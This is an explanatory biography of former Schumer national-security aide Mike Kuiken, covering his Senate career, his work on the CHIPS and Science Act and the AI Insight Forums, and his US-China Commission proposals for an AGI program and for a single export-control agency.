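# Mike Kuiken: Senate national-security adviser and US-China Commission member

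## Who is Mike Kuiken, and how did he become Schumer's national-security adviser?

Michael (Mike) Kuiken is an American national-security specialist who worked on the US Senate staff for nearly 23 years. His last post there, which he left in May 2024, was national-security adviser to Chuck Schumer of New York, the leader of the Senate Democrats. He now sits on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the US-China Commission), a 12-member body that Congress created in 2000 to report to it on the security implications of trade with China. He is the commission's vice chair for the 2026 report.

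Kuiken's career matters to AI and China policy because, while working for Schumer, he worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that funds semiconductor manufacturing in the United States, and on Senate leaders' first broad effort at AI legislation. How much he contributed to either is harder to establish, because Senate aides draft and negotiate bills out of public view. Most of the public evidence about his role comes from short biographies published with his later posts and from the praise of Schumer, his boss at the time.

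The fullest of the biographies, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Michael Kuiken*, lists a bachelor's degree in political science and economics from Calvin University in Michigan and a master's in international commerce and policy from George Mason University in Virginia. It gives no year for either. Kuiken began his Senate career with Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat who was his party's senior member on the Armed Services Committee from 1997 until he retired in January 2015. In a speech bidding Kuiken farewell on May 2, 2024, Schumer said he had joined Levin's staff a few months before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Congressional Record printed the speech under the name of the aviation bill then before the Senate, *Securing Growth and Robust Leadership in American Aviation Act* (2024). Kuiken's start was close to June 2001, when Democrats took control of the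 Senate and Levin became the committee's chairman.

### The Armed Services Committee

Kuiken spent more than 12 years as a professional staff member of that committee, according to *Michael Kuiken*, a biography on the website of UC San Diego's China center. "Professional staff member" is the formal title for a policy specialist employed by a committee rather than by a senator's own office. These specialists usually cover a fixed set of subjects for years. They review the Pentagon's budget request for those subjects, question officials about it, visit the relevant programs and bases, prepare senators for hearings and draft bills.

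Most of this feeds into one law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy for the coming year. The cycle normally starts in late winter, when the president sends Congress a budget request. The House and Senate Armed Services committees hold hearings on it through the spring. Their staffs use the results to draft provisions and funding tables, which committee members then amend and vote on in a session called a markup. The Senate committee holds its markup mostly in closed session. Each chamber works on its own version, and negotiators settle the differences, with staff doing much of the line-by-line bargaining. The final text usually passes in December.

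The NDAA authorizes spending up to a stated level, but a separate appropriations law has to provide the money. Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961, so members whose proposals have no other route into law try to attach them to it. By the last weeks of the year, party leaders have a large say in which of these proposals stay in, so an aide who knows the bill from the committee's side is useful to them.

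The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Majority and Non-Designated Staff* (2013), a staff list from February 11, 2013, names Kuiken among ten professional staff members and shows who covered each subject. He alone covered US Africa Command and US Southern Command, the military headquarters responsible for Africa and most of Latin America. He was also the only one assigned to the Middle East, counterdrug programs and information operations. He shared Central Command, which runs US forces in the Middle East, with two colleagues, and combating terrorism with four. He shared export controls, the rules that restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, with Peter Levine, the committee's general counsel.

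Another aide, Russell Shaffer, handled China as part of covering the Asia-Pacific region and Pacific Command. Robie Samanta Roy covered science and technology, and two other aides covered cybersecurity. Of the subjects listed next to Kuiken's name, only export controls looks like a forerunner of his later work on technology competition with China. He came to that field fairly late, after working on the wars and crises of the decade after 2001.

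In his speech, Schumer said Kuiken had a hand in legislation on protecting troops deployed in the Middle East, sanctions against Iran, the response to the Arab Spring and counterterrorism. Kuiken's list of assignments cannot tie him to any particular provision, but it makes this part of Schumer's account more credible, because an aide with that portfolio would have been the natural person to work on all four.

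### In the leader's office

Kuiken moved to Schumer's staff at about the time Schumer became Democratic leader in January 2017. Schumer's farewell speech does not describe the hiring, so the reasons given here are inferred. A new leader needed someone who knew the defense bill and the people who wrote it, and Kuiken had been on the committee for over a decade.

A party leader's adviser covers more ground than a committee staffer. The adviser follows what all the committees are doing on defense, foreign policy and intelligence, tells the leader what is coming and how to vote, and negotiates for the leader with the other party's office, the House and the White House, but has no fixed portfolio or bill of their own. *Michael Kuiken*, a short biography from his time in the post by the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, lists oversight of the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments,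 the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies. Kuiken's leverage grew in January 2021, when Schumer went from minority leader to majority leader and began deciding what reached the Senate floor.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Commission Member*, a biography dated May 10, 2024, describes the job of Schumer's national-security adviser as the Senate's most senior national-security staff role. That is a fair description of the adviser's access but less so of the adviser's rank, because an adviser to the majority leader has no authority over the staff directors of the Armed Services, Foreign Relations or Intelligence committees, who answer to their own chairs, and the Republican leader has an adviser too.

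According to the same biography, he was a "Gang of Eight" staffer for more than seven years. The group consists of the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees. Federal law normally requires the president to report covert operations to the full intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only these eight. They also receive other briefings too sensitive to share widely. In its biography of Michael Casey, a former staff director of the Senate Intelligence Committee, the consultancy Capstone describes the group as the most sensitive channel between Congress and the executive branch.

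The law names members of Congress, not their aides, so "Gang of Eight staffer" is an informal term with no legal status. Such an aide helps one of the eight prepare for such matters and follow up on them, with whatever access the case allows. Much of that work happens in a SCIF, a secure room for handling classified information, and Schumer joked in the speech about how much time Kuiken spent in one. Because the work involves classified information, this part of Kuiken's record is the hardest for outsiders to check.

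### Fitting the dates together

The news site Axios reported in June 2023 that he had been Schumer's adviser for more than six years, but eleven months later, when it reported his departure, it said more than five years.

| Published figure | Source and date | Start it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 23 years in the Senate | US-China Commission, May 2024 | Shortly after May 2001 |
| Adviser for more than six years | Axios, June 2023 | By June 2017 |
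| Gang of Eight staffer for over seven years | US-China Commission, May 2024 | By May 2017 |
| Adviser for over five years | Schumer in the Congressional Record, May 2024 | By May 2019 |

Each of these figures is a minimum, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but it would be odd to describe seven years as more than five. Perhaps Kuiken joined Schumer's staff in early 2017 and received the title of adviser only in 2018 or 2019. Or Schumer's office may have used an old figure in the speech, and Axios repeated it when quoting the speech. The second explanation is simpler, though nothing rules out the first.

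On either reading, Kuiken was working for Schumer by the spring of 2017. His seven years of staffing the Gang of Eight could not have begun at the Armed Services Committee, because that committee's leaders do not belong to the group.

About three years of Kuiken's Senate career are unaccounted for. He spent nearly 23 years in the Senate, including a little over seven with Schumer, which leaves between 15 and 16, and the committee accounts for "more than 12" of those. The gap is about five years if he joined Schumer's office later than the Gang of Eight figure implies. The missing years most likely came at the beginning. Schumer spoke of "Carl Levin's staff", which could mean the senator's personal office. A few years there followed by 12 on the committee would run without a break from 2001 to the start of 2017, and would mean that Kuiken stayed on the committee for about two years after Levin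 retired. This is a guess, because his biographies do not account for the missing years and the 2013 staff list places him on the committee at only one date.

### The AI forums and the roadmap

By the summer of 2023, Kuiken's job included AI. Axios listed him and Jon Cardinal, Schumer's economic policy director, first in a guide to the Democratic aides behind the coming AI legislation, and expected the two to be instrumental in getting a law passed. Schumer thus had separate aides for the economic and security sides of his AI work from the start.

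Schumer held nine closed meetings, called the AI Insight Forums, between September and December 2023. He convened them with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. In a Senate hearing, a few witnesses testify in public and senators take turns questioning them for some minutes each. At the forums, a larger group of executives, researchers, union officials and advocates talked around a table for hours, without cameras, with whichever senators chose to come. Many of the guests published written statements, but there are no public transcripts. More than 60 senators attended the first meeting, where the guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, objected to technology executives briefing the Senate there in private.

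Later forums covered innovation, work, high-risk uses, elections, privacy and liability, and copyright. The final two forums, both held on December 6, 2023, were closest to Kuiken's field. The eighth covered the long-term risk that advanced AI will escape human control or help someone cause mass harm, and what testing or limits the government should require. Schumer invited computer scientists who disagreed about this risk. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had publicly warned of catastrophe, while Andrew Ng thought such fears were overblown and worried more about what regulation would do to open research. Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic also attended. The ninth forum covered national security, chiefly how the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies should adopt AI and how the United States could stay ahead of China. Its guests included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, Alex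 Karp of the defense software company Palantir, and civil-liberties lawyers concerned about surveillance.

On May 15, 2024, the four senators published their conclusions as a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. Their largest proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defense, a level that an earlier national commission on AI and security had recommended. They also backed a federal privacy law and asked committees to work out when developers should have to test a model before releasing it. In the section on national security, they asked for a better definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive domains, and for an assessment of how likely and how dangerous it was. They wanted Congress to examine whether the Commerce Department needed new powers over AI exports, including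 security features built into chips.

A week before the roadmap came out, Schumer said in the Congressional Record (2024) for May 8 that it was meant to help committees "fine-tune their work on AI legislation." The roadmap was not a bill and left the drafting to those committees. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a comprehensive AI law.

Kuiken's role in the forums and the roadmap is known only in outline. The US-China Commission credits him with "a key role" in establishing the forums, and UC San Diego credits him with establishing and managing them. An earlier source supports these biographies, since the Axios guide put him at the center of Schumer's AI effort before the first forum met. The available sources don't give specifics, such as which guests he picked or which passages of the roadmap he drafted. His job title suggests that he had more to do with the security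 forum and the security section than with the rest, but no testimony confirms this.

### Departure

Kuiken's last week on Capitol Hill was the week before the roadmap's release, a Schumer spokesperson told Axios. He was leaving for the private sector, and Schumer had already appointed him to the US-China Commission.

In an unusually warm farewell on May 2, Schumer said he was "sad, grateful, verklempt, happy, moved" and called Kuiken one of the best staffers he had ever had, a man on whom senators of both parties had come to rely. He said the CHIPS and Science Act, for which he also credited several other aides, would not have happened without Kuiken, and neither would the NDAA "for so many years". He added that without Kuiken the Senate "would be nowhere" in preparing for what AI will mean for national security.

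The claim about the NDAA cannot be literally true, because Congress had passed the bill every year for four decades before Kuiken arrived. The AI claim is vaguer and harder to test. When Schumer made it, the forums were over and the roadmap was still two weeks away. The farewell speech is better evidence of how much Schumer trusted Kuiken than of what Kuiken achieved. Kuiken missed the speech, and Schumer told the Senate that he was probably in the SCIF or at a swim meet with one of his children.

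## What did he do on the Endless Frontier Act and the CHIPS and Science Act?

The CHIPS and Science Act is the easiest to check of the achievements that Schumer credited to Kuiken. It took almost three years to go from public proposal to law, senators debated it on the floor, and several of its negotiators have since described the process. They describe Kuiken as one of the Schumer aides who worked hardest on the bill, but they do not link him to any particular clause or bargain, and they credit other aides more clearly with the drafting.

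### A research fund becomes a bill

Bloomberg Law's *Gym Discussion Forges Unusual Senate Alliance to Pass China Bill* (2021) traces the idea for the legislation to a conversation in a gym between Senator Schumer and his Republican colleague Todd Young about how to respond to China's rise. Schumer gave much the same account in the Senate in July 2022, recorded in the Congressional Record's *CHIPS Act of 2022* (2022), and said he had approached Young in 2019.

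On November 5 of that year, Schumer first described a draft publicly, at a conference on AI and national security. The federal government would give a new body $100 billion over five years to fund research in fields such as AI, quantum computing, robotics and 5G. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, then had a budget of $8.1 billion a year. According to *Schumer Floats Proposal for Major New Research-Funding Entity* (Thomas, 2019), Schumer had not settled on a structure for the new body but envisioned it as a subsidiary of the NSF. He had taken advice from Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and said that some people close to President Trump and to Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, supported the plan but had been unable to win the two men's full backing.

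Schumer and Young introduced the first Endless Frontier Act on May 21, 2020, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU), and Representatives Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, and Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, introduced a House version the next day. The bill put the $100 billion into a new technology directorate inside the NSF. The directorate's budget would start at $2 billion and reach $35 billion a year by 2024, more than four times the entire NSF budget when the bill was introduced. *Lawmakers Propose Dramatic Expansion of NSF to Boost US Technology* (Ambrose, 2020) reports that at least 35% of the money would go to university technology centers, at least 15% each to fellowships and the NSF's existing science programs, and smaller shares to test facilities and to moving inventions out of the laboratory. A further $10 billion would pay for 10 to 15 technology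 hubs in places that were not yet leading centers.

The NSF relies mainly on outside scientists to judge research proposals, but the bill allowed the new directorate to hire program managers like those at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Those managers have wide freedom to choose projects and steer them toward a result.

Some scientists feared that the directorate would crowd out basic research. The sponsors had anticipated this, so the bill barred funding for the directorate in any year when the rest of the NSF's budget fell, adjusted for inflation. Arden Bement, a former NSF director, still thought the plan was a mistake and wanted applied research to stay with agencies with specific missions, such as defense or energy. France Córdova, who had just left the same post, supported it because she thought basic and applied research had become more closely connected. The bill made no progress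 in that Congress.

Schumer and Young joined John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, in pushing a separate program of incentives for American chip plants into the NDAA, which became law in January 2021. Kuiken had worked on the annual NDAA for more than a decade, so he may well have worked on the chip program too, but there is no mention of this in Schumer's account or the later biographies.

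### The Senate's larger bill

In February 2021, a month after becoming majority leader, Schumer told the Senate's committees to write a package on competition with China, with the Endless Frontier Act as its centerpiece. *Senate Aiming to Pass Endless Frontier Act and Chip Funding This Spring* (Ambrose, 2021) reported that he also wanted emergency money for the chip program. A worldwide chip shortage was stopping production at car plants at the time. The act's sponsors reintroduced it in April and kept its main amounts, $100 billion for technology research and $10 billion for regional hubs, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer, Senator Young, and Representatives Khanna and Gallagher Introduce Endless Frontier Act*.

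The Senate Commerce Committee then rewrote the bill. Gerry Petrella, who was Schumer's policy director, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Pass the CHIPS and Science Act* that the committee's leaders, Maria Cantwell of Washington and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, disliked how it was drafted. The committee cut the directorate's share to about $29 billion and directed about $17 billion to the Energy Department, whose laboratories already did research in many of the same fields. According to the committee's summary, its additions included a Commerce Department program to find weak points in supply chains, $2 billion for the older types of chip that carmakers use, and an authorization bill for NASA. The committee approved the result 24 to 4 on May 12.

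Schumer's substitute text expanded the bill again on the Senate floor. It added work from the committees on foreign relations, homeland security, banking, finance and others, and renamed the bill the US Innovation and Competition Act. It also included $52 billion in emergency appropriations for chips. The Batavian, a local news site in New York that carried Schumer's announcement, reported that $49.5 billion of this would go into a fund to be spent over five years. The broader bill gave more senators a reason to vote for it. The Finance Committee, for example, insisted on including a program of trade preferences for developing countries.

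Senators also fought over what the bill should include. Cornyn tried to remove a rule that builders of subsidized chip plants pay the locally prevailing wage, and lost 42 to 58. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a package of 42 amendments that both parties' managers had agreed to. The Senate passed the bill 68 to 32 on June 8, 2021, with 19 Republicans in favor, according to the Congressional Record's *Endless Frontier Act* (2021).

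### Stalemate with the House

The bill then stalled for a year. Petrella says House Democrats resented having no part in the Senate bill, and they wrote and passed their own, the America COMPETES Act. Informal talks between the two chambers produced no agreement. Late in 2021 Schumer's office threatened to attach the Senate bill to the NDAA, which would have made it harder for other members to get their own proposals into the defense bill. Senate Republicans and House Democrats disliked the idea. In return for dropping it, Schumer won a promise of a formal conference committee, a now seldom-used panel of members from both chambers who negotiate a single text.

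The conference opened in May 2022 and made good progress until McConnell said Republicans would not sign an agreement while Democrats prepared a separate climate and tax bill to pass without Republican votes. By then an election was a few months away. According to Petrella, negotiators looked for what everyone could accept. Chip subsidies and most of the science provisions had wide support in both parties. The negotiators dropped the trade provisions and some of the Senate's immigration provisions and research restrictions because they were too controversial for House Democrats to settle in the time left.

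For some weeks it looked as if Congress would drop the science provisions too and keep only the chip money. Roll Call's *How the ‘chips-plus’ bill grew by nearly 1,000 pages* (2022) describes how they got back in. On July 13 Schumer and Cantwell held a classified briefing for all senators on the risk of falling behind foreign competitors, and Cantwell recalled members asking afterward why the danger would be limited to chips. Meanwhile, Democratic aides on the Commerce Committee finished the science text, using what the conference had largely agreed on and guessing what all sides would accept on the rest. At least five senators said they would not vote for a bill limited to chips.

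On July 19 the Senate held a procedural vote that Schumer treated as a test of support for the broader bill. After 64 senators voted in favor, Schumer added nearly 1,000 pages to the bill. Cantwell estimated that 995 of them had already passed the Senate in 2021, but the House had won changes, including more money and clearer language for the NSF's traditional basic research. Wicker secured a rule reserving 20% of the NSF money for states that usually win little of it. House Republicans never approved the science section. Commerce Committee Democrats said they had sent it to the Republicans for comment and heard nothing back.

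The Senate passed the CHIPS and Science Act by 64 votes to 33 on July 27, 2022, and the House passed it the next day. President Biden signed it on August 9, according to Daniel Goetzel, who joined the NSF that year and later collected the recollections of people involved. Schumer had told senators that a bill with the remaining conference proposals would reach the floor in September, but it did not. *Schumer Plans China-Focused Follow-Up to CHIPS and Science Act* (Thomas, 2023) reported that he was still trying to revive some of the omitted China provisions in May 2023.

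### Money provided and money permitted

The CHIPS and Science Act appropriated about $52 billion for chips, so the Commerce Department could begin awarding grants without another vote of Congress. About $39 billion of this was for building and equipping plants, and $11 billion was for research and development. Companies could also claim a tax credit for 25% of what they invested in chip plants. Cantwell put the cost of the chip provisions, including the credit, at $76 billion over ten years.

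For science, the law mostly authorized spending. Roll Call reported a total of $102 billion over five years for the NSF and the Commerce Department, including its standards institute, which was $52 billion more than at existing funding levels. Of the total, $81 billion was for the NSF, including $20 billion for its technology directorate. Schumer and Young had asked for five times as much for the directorate in 2020, and the $20 billion still depended on yearly appropriations laws.

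Congress can authorize a program without funding it, as it first did with the chip program. The NDAA created the program in January 2021 without any money, and Biden said that February that it needed "literally $37 billion" in the short term. Congress took another 18 months to appropriate funds. It never appropriated most of the authorized increase for science. Goetzel says the NSF received its largest one-year increase ever after the CHIPS and Science Act passed, but its budget then fell back to about $9.1 billion in 2024. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave the agency $8.75 billion of the roughly $17.8 billion the act authorized.

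By the time Biden left office in January 2025, the Commerce Department had signed awards for most of the chip money, more than $33 billion. President Trump attacked the law in an address to Congress that March, and Schumer answered, in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Statement On The Bipartisan CHIPS And Science Act*, that the subsidies were needed to close the cost gap with Asia. Congress left the program in place, and in July 2025 it raised the tax credit to 35% for plants that begin operating in 2026 or later. In August the administration took a stake of about 10% in Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that the government had promised the company but not yet paid.

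### The objection to the cost

Fiscal conservatives opposed the bill mainly because it included no way to pay for its spending. In June 2021 Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, told the Senate that a country almost $30 trillion in debt could not afford a bill costing more than $250 billion, and that passing it would break the Senate's rule against adding to the deficit. Paul also said the bill would add over $250 billion to the debt. He argued that federal spending was already adding to inflation and that more debt would weaken the United States against China.

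Cantwell, who managed the bill on the floor, first responded to Scott's objection on procedure. If upheld, the objection would have stripped out the chip money and most of what the other committees had contributed. The Senate voted 72 to 28 to waive the rule behind it. Cantwell then compared the bill to the Manhattan Project and described its funding as only "a little R&D dollars". Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, calculated that spending the same share of the budget on research as in the Apollo years would cost $900 billion over five years.

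Scott and Paul's figure looks far too high, because it counted money that Congress had only authorized as if it had been spent, and appropriators later withheld most of the science increase. Their objection is stronger against the chip subsidies, which were a definite commitment. It also came from the left in 2022, when Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, said the final bill would add over $79 billion to the deficit, nearly all of it for a profitable industry that had spent heavily on share buybacks. Cantwell answered that chips were as essential as wheat and that shortages had cost the economy $240 billion in the previous year. That is a reason to borrow the money, but she did not propose a way to pay for it.

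### Kuiken's share of the credit

The best evidence for Kuiken's role is what Schumer said on the day the Senate passed the 2021 bill. He singled out two aides, Kuiken and Jon Cardinal, who had "slaved over this bill relentlessly", and said he doubted there would have been a bill without them. Schumer said this almost three years before the farewell speech, so he was not marking a departure, and the other negotiators were in the room.

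Cantwell's thanks were less consistent. On the same day in 2021 she named three other people from Schumer's office, Mike Lynch, Meghan Taira and Petrella, but not Kuiken or Cardinal. In July 2022 she thanked Cardinal, Kuiken and Taira, but added that no one deserved more attention than Richard-Duane Chambers of her own committee staff. Statecraft quotes Schumer saying in March 2023 that the law "wouldn't have happened without Gerry Petrella". The bill nearly died several times and may have needed all of these people, but these tributes can't show who mattered most.

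The biographies give Kuiken more credit than Schumer did. One, which lists him as a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, says he "crafted and led the successful campaign" to pass the law. A later one, the Truman Center's *Mike Kuiken*, written after he became vice chair, says he "architected the legislative strategy". The later wording is narrower and fits his job better, because a leader's aides plan how to get a bill passed while committee staff write most of it. Both versions make him sound like the one person in charge, which is hard to reconcile with other accounts. Petrella recalls being told by Schumer to carry out the NDAA threat, and Goetzel describes Chris Slevin, a White House aide, as the law's chief negotiator.

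For several other aides there is a more specific record:

| Aide | Employer at the time | Recorded part in the legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Richard-Duane Chambers | Senate Commerce Committee, Democratic staff | Helped negotiate and draft the law (Axios) |
| Alan McQuinn | House Science Committee, Democratic staff | Helped draft and negotiate the law (Axios) |
| James Mazol | Roger Wicker | "Absolutely vital" in putting it together, according to Wicker (Congressional Record) |
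| Lauren O'Brien and Dan Cheever | Todd Young | Went "above and beyond" on the 2021 bill, according to Young (Congressional Record) |
| Gerry Petrella | Chuck Schumer | Carried out the NDAA threat; spoke with Cantwell before the committee vote (Statecraft) |

Even these entries are short, and some are also tributes from employers, but the descriptions of Chambers and McQuinn come from reporters. Axios described their work on the law in the 2023 guide to AI staffers that put Kuiken first, and its entry on Kuiken did not mention CHIPS. Axios reported in a companion guide to Republican aides that Cheever had by then handled Young's Commerce Committee business for nearly four years, so he was close to the committee that did most of the rewriting.

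There appears to be no independent reporting of a specific decision Kuiken made on the bill. Roll Call's detailed July 2022 account attributes the drafting to Commerce Committee aides and the vote-counting to senators, and does not name him. His most likely contribution was on the security side. In 2021, Young thanked his own national-security adviser, Brandt Anderson, among others, which suggests that both sponsors' security aides worked on the bill. Schumer would also normally have asked Kuiken to help arrange a classified briefing for the whole Senate. Both points are inferences from the jobs these people held.

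People outside the Senate have also claimed a part in the law's origins. Tech Diplomacy's *Stanford Business School Case Study on Chips & Science Act*, on the website of an institute founded by the former State Department official Keith Krach, says the Endless Frontier Act was conceived in November 2019 and then presented to Schumer and Young. But by November 5 of that year, Schumer was already describing a draft he had shown to other people.

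Kuiken has claimed less credit than his biographies give him. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, he said that Schumer and Young "got together and created the legislation". He mainly recalled an early setback in his own work. In 2018 and 2019, he said, "we pushed supply chain issues", and companies pushed back hard because they regarded supply chains as their own business and did not want to share information. His account starts slightly earlier than Schumer's, which begins in 2019. In 2021 the Commerce Committee added a supply-chain program meant to work with companies on the same problem, but nothing on record shows whether Kuiken helped propose it.

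## What has he done on the US-China Commission?

In 2024 Kuiken left an office that helped decide what the Senate would pass and joined the US-China Commission, which has only an advisory role. He has since helped get two large proposals into its annual reports. The 2024 report recommended a government-backed race to AGI, and the 2025 report recommended a single body to run export controls and sanctions. Congress does not appear to have enacted either proposal.

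### How the commission works

Congress created the commission in October 2000, the year it granted China permanent normal trade relations. Until then, Congress had reviewed China's trade status annually, and members had used the debate to air complaints about human rights, labor and security as well as trade. The commission was meant to keep watch after those annual debates ended. Randall Schriver, its current chair, repeated Kuiken's account of its origins in a talk at the University of Texas, which Texas National Security Review published as *25 Years of the US-China Commission* (2026). In that account, Congress trusted neither China nor the US administration.

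The two party leaders in each chamber appoint three members each, for two-year terms. They often choose people who have worked for congressional leaders. According to the commission's *Commission Members* list, Joshua Hodges was previously national-security adviser to Speaker Mike Johnson, who appointed him, and Reva Price worked for Nancy Pelosi for more than 17 years. Chris Slevin, another member, is a former White House aide who helped negotiate the CHIPS and Science Act. In April 2026 the list had only ten names, and each Senate leader was one appointee short.

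The commission usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat. Its staff, many of whom read Chinese, do most of the research from open sources. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that when he read his first draft report, he marked five or ten passages to ask where the staff had found the information, although he had spent years reading some of the government's most sensitive intelligence. The finished report comes out in November and has about 800 pages, around 30 recommendations and sometimes a classified annex.

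Those recommendations are not binding, so they matter only if a member of Congress turns one into a bill or an official adopts it. *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, a trade-law firm's summary of the 2024 report, notes that this often doesn't happen. But Kuiken says the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal dealings with certain Chinese biotechnology companies, came from the commission. Congress put a version of it into the NDAA in December 2025. The bill dates from before he joined, so it is an example of the commission's influence rather than of his own work there.

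Kuiken calls consensus the commission's "secret sauce", because a senator can present an idea as one that appointees of all four leaders have approved. In November 2025 Price, then chair, described that year's report as unanimous "once again" in *Opening Statement of Chair Reva Price* (Price, 2025). Consensus also makes it hard to tell who was behind a given recommendation. The evidence for Kuiken's role in the two proposals most closely linked to him is mainly his own account.

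### From commissioner to vice chair

Kuiken says he asked Schumer for the appointment when he decided to leave government. He already knew the commission's work because he had gone to it for ideas as a Senate aide. Schumer had appointed him by May 10, 2024, the date on the commission's first biography of him. Schumer later reappointed him for a term that ends on December 31, 2027.

In the Texas talk, Kuiken also described the part of his Senate career that his official biographies leave out. He started in July 2001 answering phones, moved to Carl Levin's legislative staff six weeks later and stayed for two and a half years. He then spent twelve and a half years on the Armed Services Committee staff, where Jack Reed of Rhode Island kept him on after Levin retired. He became Schumer's national-security adviser on January 3, 2017, so Schumer's "over five years" understates his time in the job.

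He was still an ordinary member when he approved the 2025 report, according to the list of signatories in USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025). By April 2026 he was vice chair for the next report. The chair and vice chair come from different parties, which take turns holding each post. In 2025 the chair was Price, a Democratic appointee, and the vice chair was Schriver, a Republican appointee.

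Kuiken had expected the partisan fighting of a leader's office, but he described the first planning session for hearings as all "puppies and unicorns". He proposed a hearing on Made in China 2025, Beijing's ten-year plan to lead in advanced industries, and worked on it with Schriver. He came away most impressed by biotechnology. He thought China's investment in pharmaceuticals had also given it the laboratories and factories to make materials and chemicals from living cells.

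Kuiken and Leland Miller, a Republican appointee who runs the research firm China Beige Book, led a commission trip to the West Coast on quantum computing. Kuiken says they learned on the trip that quantum software barely exists, which is why the 2025 report proposed an institute to develop it. He overstated the point when he told ChinaTalk that no major software company was working on it, since Microsoft, Google and IBM all publish tools for programming quantum computers. A stronger argument for the institute is that people have written few useful programs with those tools.

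### The race to AGI

The commission released its 2024 report in November, about six months after Kuiken joined. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). The commission defined AGI as a system that would outdo "the sharpest human minds at every task."

The commission did not propose a budget, but it recommended two ways to advance the program. The first was to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. Congress normally provides money a year at a time, which makes it hard for an agency to promise a company the years of business that would justify building a large data center. The second was for the Pentagon to give AI its highest priority rating, known as DX, which it keeps for a few programs such as nuclear missiles.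 Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others, so the rating could have given the project priority for scarce chips and electrical equipment. A DX rating carries no money, although MeriTalk, which covers government technology, described the recommendation as giving AI programs top funding.

In early 2025 Kuiken told Axios that he had "put this idea on the table" with his fellow commissioners. He later told ChinaTalk that Cliff Sims and Jacob Helberg, both Republican appointees, had worked on it with him. Sims had served in the first Trump administration. Helberg was then an adviser to Palantir's chief executive and later became an under secretary of state.

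Kuiken argued that everyone in AI is heading toward AGI and that the United States must get there first. He told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was. He thought the United States should act before it had proof, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China had pulled ahead. He said an AGI program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had done with industry. He now sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, one of the companies that could win such contracts. His comparison with the Manhattan Project is only partly right. Companies such as DuPont built and ran plants for the project, but the Army directed it and the government owned the plants. The commission left open how much control the government would have over an AGI program.

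When Axios asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He added that there were risks the country would have to confront. His reply didn't address how to keep control of AGI, though his preference is easy to share. If nobody knows how to control such a system, it matters much less which government builds it first. The recommendations did not mention AI safety, alignment or evaluation, although elsewhere the commission asked for a review of safety testing on medical devices and consumer products from China.

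Critics concerned about AI safety objected to the idea of a race, and thought the commission had given very little evidence that China was in one. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission calling the two countries "neck and neck", with the lead depending on the technology. That judgment is about advanced technology in general and doesn't establish that Beijing has an AGI program. (The headline is also wrong to attribute the push to Congress, because the proposal came from its advisers.) Critics also found technical errors in the commission's account of AI. These don't refute the case for a US program, but they are a reason to give less weight to the commission's judgment on a technical question.

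Later testimony supports the critics on China's aims. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to practical use and were not aiming for AGI (Chan, 2026). He was describing the government, but some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they are trying to build AGI.

DeepSeek is also the best evidence for Kuiken's warning about surprise. Two months after the report came out, the company released a model much closer to the best American ones than most people in Washington had expected. But a strong model from a private company is not a state crash program, and an American crash program could persuade Beijing to start its own. Kuiken's argument doesn't address this. He treats a lack of evidence about China as a reason to hurry, and that reasoning would justify a race whether or not China was racing.

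The government has since done little that matches the proposal. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up scientific research with AI, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. AGI is not its stated goal, and Trump did not credit the commission. In the NDAA passed the next month, Congress told the Pentagon to form a steering committee to study and plan for advanced AI, including AGI. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, told Kuiken that trillions of dollars of private money had done the job without the government. Kuiken claimed only that the commission had been "way ahead of the curve on that conversation."

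### One agency for export controls and sanctions

Kuiken's main proposal in 2025 concerned how the federal government is organized. Earlier that year, he and Schriver had published an article calling for a stronger export-control operation at the Commerce Department, modeled on the Treasury, which gained more power to enforce sanctions and its own intelligence office after the September 11 attacks. A year of hearings and meetings convinced him that "we didn't go big enough," he told ChinaTalk. He and Miller then worked on a broader version.

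The result was the first item in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025). The commission wanted Congress to combine at least four offices:

- the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of sensitive technology
- the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers financial sanctions
- a State Department office that works with other countries on export controls
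- the Pentagon agency that reviews technology exports for military risk.

The new body would have law-enforcement powers and belong to the intelligence community. Kuiken considers that membership essential. The Commerce bureau can already ask the intelligence agencies for information, he says, but they do not assign people to find what it needs, although they do so for the Treasury.

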